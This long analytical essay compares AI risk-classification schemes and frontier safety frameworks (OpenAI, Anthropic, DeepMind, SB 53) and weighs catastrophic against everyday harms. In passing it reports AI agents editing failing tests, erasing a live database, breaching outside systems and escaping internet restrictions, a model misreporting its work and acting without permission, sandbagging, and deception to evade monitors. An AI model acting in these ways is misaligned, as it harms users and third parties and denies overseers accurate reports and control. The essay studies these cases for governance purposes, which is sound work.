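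In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Annex III duties had been due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The same amendment expanded the prohibited tier to include, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

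Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for a later assessment. A program that checks whether job applications are complete could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must document that decision. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, notes that authorities can impose penalties for a wrong classification.

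Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether an AI system counts as high-risk, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. By contrast, under ISO 26262, which carmakers use, an attentive driver can lower a grade from D to B. The EU's approach gives companies less reason to add a person who approves everything, but also less credit for supervision that works.

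### Canada, US agencies and drug approval

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which asks among other things how long the effects of a decision will last and whether anyone can reverse them. The score determines one of four levels:

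| Level | Share of the maximum score | Typical effects | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make it |

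Higher levels also require outside expert review, fuller explanations and approval by more senior officials. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for protective measures, such as consultation and data checks, can deduct 15% from its risk score. A system that scores 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision, even though its errors would be as hard to reverse as before.

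US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that sets out a single category of "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, health or critical infrastructure. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. If the system can't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it for that purpose unless a senior official grants a waiver.

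In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a different method in draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The company using the AI judges model influence, which is how much the AI's output counts compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm would follow from a wrong decision. Together these determine the model's risk, and higher risk calls for stronger evidence that the model can be trusted for that particular use.

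The FDA's pairing is close to the expected-loss formula, where influence roughly represents the chance that a model error leads to a wrong decision. If a laboratory test would catch nine in ten of the model's mistakes, the model causes a tenth as much harm as it would without the test. But the guidance leaves companies to judge both factors in words, so Cox's criticism of vague categories applies too.

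### One hospital agent under four schemes

Suppose an agent reads the records of 200 recently discharged patients each morning and ranks them for follow-up. Nurses have time to phone the top 50, and the others may wait a week. If the agent puts someone with a developing infection near the bottom, that person could die before anyone calls.

| Scheme | Where it would apply | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
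| EU AI Act | Any hospital in the EU | High-risk, as medical device software |
| Canadian directive | A health service run by a federal department | Level III or IV, depending on the questionnaire |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal hospital, such as one for veterans | High-impact |
| FDA draft guidance | A drug trial that uses the ranking to monitor participants | High model risk |

In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment under medical device law, and that requirement makes the agent high-risk from August 2028. Article 6(3) can't exempt it, because the exemption covers only Annex III systems. If the agent sorted patients only by the date of their next appointment, it would probably have no medical purpose and so would not be high-risk. Emergency triage is listed in Annex III, so a stand-alone system that ranked patients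 arriving at an emergency department would be high-risk earlier, from December 2027.

The other three schemes cover fewer hospitals. Provinces run most of Canada's hospitals, so the federal directive wouldn't apply to them. The US memorandum presumes that patient risk assessment is high-impact, but it doesn't bind private hospitals. The FDA's draft doesn't cover ordinary hospital care, but it includes a very similar example, in which a model decides which drug trial participants are at low risk of a dangerous reaction and can go home without overnight monitoring. The model's influence, the decision's consequence and the resulting risk are all high because the model alone makes the decision and a mistake could kill.

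All four schemes would treat the ranking as serious, mainly because it affects health. They would respond differently if nurses phoned every patient within two days and used the ranking only to choose the order of the calls. Under the FDA's method, the model would pose less risk because it would have less influence. The US category might no longer apply if the ranking had stopped being a principal basis for care. In the EU, the agent would remain high-risk as long as its intended purpose was medical.

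### Reversibility and scale

Only Canada's scheme makes reversibility an explicit part of each classification. In the EU, when the Commission decides whether to add a purpose to Annex III, Article 7 of the AI Act requires it to weigh how easily people can correct an outcome and how many people it could affect. But once a purpose is listed, providers don't repeat that assessment for each product, so a credit assessment that a bank can correct the next day is in the same tier as one that leads to someone losing their home.

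None of the four schemes puts a system in a higher class because more people use it. Suppose the hospital agent makes one fatal ranking error per 10,000 patients. A hospital that ranks 200 patients a day would have one such death every 50 days. A national health service that used the same agent to rank 200,000 patients a day would have 20 a day. The EU tier would be the same in both cases, although the expected loss would be 1,000 times as large in the national service, where a faulty update could also affect every hospital at once.

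Aviation has a similar gap. The FAA's limits apply to each flight hour, so they control the risk to a passenger but not the total number of crashes. Aircraft that exactly met the overall target of one accident in 10 million hours would have about five accidents a year if they flew 50 million hours, and about ten if they flew 100 million. A passenger may reasonably care only about the risk per hour, but a government deciding how much to spend on a widely used AI model also needs to know the expected number of accidents.

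### Agents without a fixed purpose

One objection to grading by use is that a general-purpose agent has no single use. The same assistant may book travel and summarise patients' records. Its provider can't list every use, and the person giving the instructions may not know that one of those uses is in Annex III.

Regulators mostly grade uses of AI by requiring companies to specify each system's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses intended purpose early on. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, providers must describe this purpose consistently in all their materials and, if a system has several possible uses, describe those too. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service may not be enough to keep a system out of the high-risk tier. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, interprets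 the draft to mean that such an exclusion doesn't count if the provider's marketing invites that use.

Responsibility can also move to the customer. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that turns a general assistant into a system for ranking patients becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so the provider's duties fall on the organisation that chose the dangerous use. But the hospital didn't train the model and may have little access to its training data or internals, so it is poorly placed to find out whether the model has a wrong aim. The EU also imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however customers use those models.

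The draft also covers agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A company would not escape the high-risk tier by dividing a decision among several agents, because regulators would assess the agents as one system. The US, Canadian and FDA schemes depend less on the provider's description, since they classify the particular use that an agency, department or drug company plans.

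These answers work when someone has chosen a high-risk purpose, but much less well when an agent with an ordinary purpose has dangerous access. The Replit agent that erased a live database was writing software, and the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending. Neither purpose is listed in Annex III. Similarly, if a hospital let an AI office assistant edit patients' records to correct addresses, a classification based on that task would miss what else the assistant could do to the records.

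A company could close part of this gap by grading permissions as well as purposes. Reading a public web page might need no approval, sending an email might need a log, and changing a patient's record might need a second person's approval. Each permission would keep its grade whatever the agent's task. Engineers using IEC 61508 similarly assign a safety level to a specific function, not to the whole plant. Grading permissions wouldn't catch every problem, because an agent could combine several harmless permissions to cause harm, and OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them.

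### How much of the required work is alignment?

Very little of what the tiers require is alignment work in the narrow sense of making sure that a system has the right aim. The EU's high-risk tier has seven main technical requirements, in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act:

| Requirement | Main kind of work | Could it reveal a wrong aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Analysis and testing | Yes, if someone thinks to look for one |
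| Data governance | Checking training and test data | Sometimes, if the data rewards the wrong behaviour |
| Technical documentation, logging and instructions for users (three requirements) | Documentation | Logs may show it afterwards |
| Human oversight | Human review | Only if the reviewer notices |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Testing and engineering | Only if the tests are hard to game |

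An agent that edits failing tests could do well on several of these requirements. Its paperwork could be complete and its logs accurate, and its measured accuracy could be excellent because it has learned to produce good measurements. The duty to manage risks arguably requires providers to treat this behaviour as a foreseeable risk and test for it, but the Act doesn't specify how to check what a model is trying to do.

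The other schemes have a similar balance. Canada's directive focuses on explanation, outside review and human decisions, while the US memorandum focuses on testing, monitoring and appeals. The FDA's draft comes closest to requiring more evidence about the model itself as the stakes rise, but that evidence concerns whether the model's output is reliable for one purpose. This approach is better suited to a model that predicts drug reactions than to an agent that can act.

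Engineering standards have a related gap, because they were written for machines without aims. Van Eikema Hommes notes that ISO 26262 defines a hazard as the result of a malfunction, meaning a failure to meet the manufacturer's design intent. Harm can also occur when every part works as intended. For example, a recommendation system could polarise its users while doing what its owner wants, and there would be no malfunction to grade.

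Human oversight is the requirement most likely to stop an agent whose misalignment nobody has detected. The AI Act requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. That awareness may not be enough to make a nurse question a bad ranking after seeing hundreds of sensible ones in a row. The hospital could protect patients more dependably by phoning all of them within two days, because a bad ranking could then delay a call by at most two days, even if the agent remained just as misaligned.

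## How do AI developers and frontier AI laws decide what counts as catastrophic?

AI developers and frontier AI laws treat a harm as catastrophic if it is very large and happens in one of a few ways, such as through a biological attack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Where they give numbers, the thresholds range from about 50 deaths to thousands. These rules grade a model by what it can do, so they still work for a general-purpose assistant, whereas the EU's high-risk tier depends on what a system is for.

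### Six definitions

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (rewritten in February 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025).

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying the law to affect AI policy across the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply.

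| Document | Size of harm | How the model must be involved | Does a model's own misaligned conduct count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | It makes possible something that people could not do with the tools of 2021 | Yes, as one of two main routes to harm |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | It materially contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or by evading control | Yes |
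| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's since amendments in 2026 (the original bill had 100 people or $1 billion) | Largely the same | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code | No figure, but a significant effect on the EU market, public health, safety, security, rights or society | The risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely | Yes, loss of control is one of four risks in the code |
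| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No single figure for all threats | It helps people make known or new chemical and biological weapons, automates research, or has the chance to commit serious sabotage | Yes, as sabotage |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, with no figure | It reaches a critical level of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research | Yes, if it could undermine human control |

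OpenAI uses two of these definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with California's law and the EU code, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would meet that definition but fall short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two definitions may differ. It set the higher bar in the Preparedness Framework so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

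California's phrase "a single incident" leaves out harm that accumulates across many incidents. Suppose a national health service uses an AI agent to rank patients for follow-up, and its errors kill 20 people a day, or 7,300 a year, but no single error kills more than one person. Even if a court treated all the deaths from one faulty update as a single incident, the definition would still exclude them, because a bad ranking is not a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or an escape from control.

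The Preparedness Framework also covers fewer risks than its figures alone would include. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if its risk meets five criteria: the path to harm is plausible, the ability can be measured, the harm would be severe, the outcome was not possible without advanced AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

That last criterion gives priority to irreversible errors. It also makes slow harm hard to include, because people can argue at each stage that a remedy is still available. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria. The EU code does include harmful manipulation, so OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework. There, the company calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

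### When a model causes the harm itself

All six documents cover misaligned conduct, but they identify it in different ways. California's test is whether the conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Murder and theft normally require intent, so the power-grid agent that overloads a line because it doesn't know about the maintenance would probably fall outside this part of the definition. An agent that cut the power to extort money could fall within it. This is close to the distinction between a mistake and a wrong aim, but courts would still have to decide what intent means for a model.

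SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents in which nobody was hurt, including some that are evidence of misalignment. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework grades loss of control in three tiers. In the lowest, a model deceives people only in narrow situations where someone strongly prompts it to. In the middle tier, it does complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of tests. In the highest, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

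These tiers measure whether a model could deceive its developer, not whether it would. More dangerous models are also harder to grade, since a model in the top tier could hide the abilities that put it there. OpenAI responds by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests can't rule it out. If a model underperforms on purpose, the Preparedness Framework suggests assuming it has the highest ability consistent with the evidence. Both rules are sensible, but they help only if someone suspects that the test results are too low.

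### From a threshold to a decision

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI goes from a possible catastrophe to a decision about a model in five steps:

1. OpenAI describes the ability that would open a path to severe harm, at two levels. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful weaknesses. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.
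2. Staff run automated tests with scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, because an attacker might get past the refusals. Experts can then investigate further.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too.
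5. The group recommends a decision, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Other developers' early policies had a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found that all three included tests of a model's full abilities and conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

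The fourth step depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI attaches no number to that phrase. If a severe event would cost $200 billion, a 1% chance per year is an expected annual loss of $2 billion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance is an expected annual loss of $20 million. OpenAI's leaders could call either risk sufficiently minimized. The American aviation regulator, by contrast, permits a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), AI Lab Watch considered the 2025 version clearly better than the first, but not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

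A developer can also meet the requirement without showing that its model is aligned. OpenAI lists five arguments that misalignment won't lead to severe harm. Two are about alignment itself, either that the model avoids harm even in new situations without instructions or that it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out. The other three are that the model can't act autonomously, that people and other AI systems would catch it misbehaving, and that it lacks the access to do damage. For an agent that edits failing tests, restricted access might be easier to demonstrate than alignment, but that argument weakens once a model is good at breaking into systems.

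This may be why OpenAI ties misalignment safeguards most directly to hacking ability. OpenAI requires them before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, whereas for High biological ability it specifies safeguards against misuse and theft. AI Lab Watch objected that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment. When any High model can also carry out long plans unaided, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment as a "potential response", but not as a fixed requirement.

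### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) named Astra the first model to reach that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

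OpenAI released Astra but limited its advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also made Astra stricter with accounts that seemed risky. In tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. These figures may make Astra look safer than it is. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in longer conversations.

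A second set of safeguards was designed in case Astra itself misbehaved. Monitors check its reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action, while a task running through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Measures meant to prevent a catastrophe can therefore disrupt ordinary tasks as well.

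OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the conduct that led to the Hugging Face breach. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but by the 3/n rule, even 300 tests without an attempted attack would show only that Astra's rate is probably below 1 in 100. A new model may also easily recognise a test modelled on a famous incident.

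OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring the company's own research uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being checked. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is quick enough to interrupt a break-in that takes days, but too slow to prevent a loss like that of PocketOS, whose database and backups were gone in seconds.

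### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version doesn't specify those safeguards, but OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. By then it had set new requirements for isolating and monitoring training, and it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

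OpenAI wrote those requirements and judged itself against them within a few weeks, while parts of the work continued. A generous reading is that they supplied the missing standard and that the delays show the threshold constrained OpenAI. A stricter reading, that OpenAI should have set the standard beforehand, seems closer to the text, because the purpose of setting a rule in advance is to avoid choosing it when a valuable model is waiting. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, but its *Safety* page lists no new version among the announcements from 7 October to 9 November.

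### Anthropic's ratings for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing report that accompanies the model, rates several threats separately. It places the model above the CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and below CB-2, which concerns new weapons that could do far more damage. It rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the card for Opus 5.

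Anthropic released the model. A higher rating does not necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 has worse aims than Opus 5, since a more capable model with the same aims can do more harm. The cause of the higher rating still matters to someone deciding what to delegate. Restricting access would help in either case, but if the aims are worse, the developer should also find out what went wrong in training.

As in a risk matrix, a change from "very low" to "low" gives little idea of how much the estimated risk rose. If "very low" meant a chance below 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant a chance below 1 in 1,000, the estimate could have risen tenfold or barely moved.

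### An alignment failure stops a release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after the original Astra came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the company pulled the model because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

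Here the alignment results directly changed the decision. It was enough to show that the model had become worse at telling the truth and staying within its task, and nobody had to show that it could kill thousands of people. The decision also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next. An owner who trusted Astra with a high-stakes job would have had no good reason to automatically trust its successor.

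It is less clear that high stakes caused the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as a normal business decision, made because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its work is a poor product even for low-stakes tasks such as editing spreadsheets. The case shows that OpenAI will hold back a model with visible faults, but not that it would hold back a popular and profitable one because of a small chance of disaster.

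OpenAI also kept the underlying model and hopes to train future versions from it. That makes sense if the faults came from the last stage of training. If the underlying model already had them, further training might teach it to hide them, and OpenAI would need more than a better score on the same tests to show that they were gone.

### Safety cases before training

The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, and in September an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during training, so checking models only before release is too late. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a very capable model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling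 Arguments* that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases to justify deploying a system, whereas OpenAI's proposal would apply them while a model is still in training.

According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team would have to document how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, for example by repairing training tasks that reward cheating. It would also have to document how it isolates the model from other systems and how it will detect misconduct. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

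A member of another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors and the board's safety committee get access to the documents. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security weakness.

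Three vetoes add little protection if all the reviewers accept the same mistaken assumption. The dissent is therefore an important part of the proposal, provided its writer can run new tests and doesn't depend on the training team for promotion. OpenAI also plans to assess the leaders responsible for a run partly on safety, which gives them a reason to write a sound case and perhaps also a reason not to report a bad result.

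Mowshowitz thinks that full implementation would be a great improvement but still not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well as managers. He would also count any misaligned action a model attempts as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it, which would provide far more evidence. If safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts, a developer that counts only the successful ones records one incident instead of 100.

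OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Even a clearly structured safety case can't settle the disputes over what alignment tests show.

By mid-November the company had begun to apply parts of the plan. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards from training to public release. OpenAI disclosed that the September incident had led it to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It no longer connects frontier training to the live internet, and a new system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system shortens the response once someone has decided to act, but the decision can still take much longer.

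OpenAI also revised its Model Spec on 29 October, making faithfulness to human intent its foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The spec doesn't set thresholds for harm, and OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully follow it.

### Developers grade themselves

The company that stands to profit from a model usually decides whether it is too dangerous to release. Kumari reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and outside testing depends on whether the company considers it warranted and feasible. California's law puts pressure on developers to keep their promises, but they write most of those promises themselves. A company that sets itself a strict rule may take on more legal risk than a company that sets a vague one.

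*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, calls for government agencies to set common hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks.

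Developers can reply that they know their models best and that competition can raise standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says, for example, that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rivals become more interested in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and argues that the company's strategy also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI.

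Developers' expertise is a good reason to have them run tests, but a weaker reason to let them choose the acceptable level of risk, because most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no share in the profits. Examiners inside the companies could use the developers' knowledge without leaving the final judgement to them. A common scale would still not measure how likely a particular model is to cause harm.

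### Thresholds that move

Developers have also loosened their risk limits as their models came closer to reaching them. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Experts disagreed about the change. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk enough. But that limit was fixed, whereas the new wording, "sufficiently minimize", lets OpenAI judge how much risk is acceptable.

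In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. OpenAI's framework includes a narrower version of this argument. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

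The argument has some force, because a pause by one company prevents little harm if another releases an equally dangerous model the next month. It is much weaker when the danger comes from the company's own misaligned model, since a rival's recklessness doesn't make that model safer to run. It also gives every developer the same excuse to weaken its safeguards. If three companies each keep their safeguards slightly above those of the worst competitor, a fourth with almost none can lead all three to lower theirs.

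Some revisions are improvements, because researchers learn more about what models can do and which tests are useful. Timing is one way to identify them. A change made long before any model is near the threshold is easier to trust than one that allows a finished model to go on sale.

### Harm just below the line

A threshold of thousands of deaths excludes many serious harms. Twenty incidents that each killed 40 people would kill 800 in total, but none would meet either of OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms. It does cover misuse and ordinary product faults, but the strictest requirements, such as safeguards during development, apply only to the listed dangers.

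Small incidents can also reveal aims that would matter in a large one. When an OpenAI agent got past the controls of Australia's Medicare portal, it did not come close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer that used those thresholds to decide which incidents to investigate would have ignored this one, even though a more capable agent with the same disregard for barriers could do far more harm in a hospital network or power grid.

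## Should alignment effort go mostly to the worst outcomes?

OpenAI's strictest safeguards apply only to dangers that could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The case for concentrating alignment research in the same way has five premises:

1. The expected harm from an error is its probability multiplied by its severity.
2. Severity varies over many orders of magnitude, from a wasted minute to the death of everyone.
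3. A rare catastrophe can therefore contribute more expected harm than all common errors combined.
4. Extinction is worse than its death toll suggests, because nobody would be left to recover.
5. Effort should go wherever the expected harm is greatest.

A hypothetical AI system makes 10,000 errors a year that cost $10,000 each, or $100 million in total. It also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, which averages $1 billion a year. The catastrophe accounts for ten times as much expected harm as the everyday errors, even though there is a 90% chance that it would not happen in a century.

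The third premise says only that a catastrophe *can* dominate the total. Whether it does depends on how likely AI is to cause one.

### From today's failures to future ones

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, tries to judge that danger from misalignment that has already happened. One of his two examples is an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets because this scored more than finishing the race. The other example is ChatGPT in early 2023, which stated falsehoods confidently and could be prompted to make racist remarks, although OpenAI had trained it to avoid both.

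Dung argues that a lack of skill doesn't explain these failures. Finishing the boat race is easier than finding the loop, and a weaker agent might have raced as intended. Small changes to a prompt also improve a chatbot's answers, which suggests it already had the knowledge it needed. The argument is more convincing for the boat than for the falsehoods, some of which may have come from a lack of knowledge.

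He finds that the misalignment in these cases was hard to predict or detect, was hard to fix, and arose under several training methods. It also made the systems less useful, and developers got it by default unless they worked to prevent it.

Dung expects more capable AI to do more harm when misaligned and to be harder to align. A better agent finds more loopholes, and people will struggle to check scientific work by an AI that is better at science than they are. An AI that understands how its developers train and test it might behave well until it can resist correction. Developers fix today's systems by trial and error, which stops working if the first serious error can't be reversed.

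Two considerations point the other way. Developers have less reason to release a misaligned system if misalignment makes it less useful, and a more capable AI may learn more accurately from human feedback. The first offers little protection against a deceptive AI, which would seem useful until it was too late.

The Hugging Face breach supports part of this, because the agents' skill at hacking made their cheating more harmful. But a catastrophe on the scale of extinction also requires an AI that could overpower people and has aims that lead it to do so. Dung acknowledges that he hasn't defended every step, and he concludes only that if developers build AI within the next few decades that rivals or exceeds people in many fields, aligning it could be very difficult.

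### What the next project would achieve

The fifth premise is the weakest, because you can't tell from the size of a problem how far extra work would reduce it. Suppose the owner of the invented system can fund projects at $10 million each. The first project on everyday errors would remove 20% of them and save $20 million a year. The first project on the catastrophe would cut its probability by 1.5%, from 0.1% to 0.0985%, and save an average of $15 million a year. The everyday project would save more for the same money, even though the catastrophe is the bigger problem.

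Later projects usually achieve less, because people solve the easy parts first. If each project removes the same share of whatever harm remains, the yearly savings are:

| Project | On everyday errors | On the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First | $20 million | $15 million |
| Second | $16 million | $14.8 million |
| Third | $12.8 million | $14.6 million |

The right division of effort depends on the size of the budget. An owner who can fund two projects should devote both to everyday errors, while an owner who can fund 13 should devote two to everyday errors and 11 to the catastrophe.

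The answer also depends on what other people are already doing. Companies have good commercial reasons to fix faults that their customers notice, so the owner would probably fund the first two everyday projects anyway. A government or charity would then do more good by funding work on the catastrophe. Kolt (2024) argues that developers underinvest in safety partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. A trillion-dollar loss is an extreme case, since no developer could pay for it.

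The same reasoning applies to some everyday harms. A chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it may be good for sales, and an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers harms someone who isn't a customer. Companies have little commercial incentive to fix either problem, so outside funding could achieve a lot there too.

### How well must anyone know the probability?

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI vary widely. Dung cites a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median answers to two questions about extinction were 5% and 10%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this estimate "not unreasonable", and objects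 that the public debate treats people who build AI as the best judges of its dangers.

With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction within a decade amounts to 80 million expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 800. Sensible planning requires some idea of which figure is closer to the truth.

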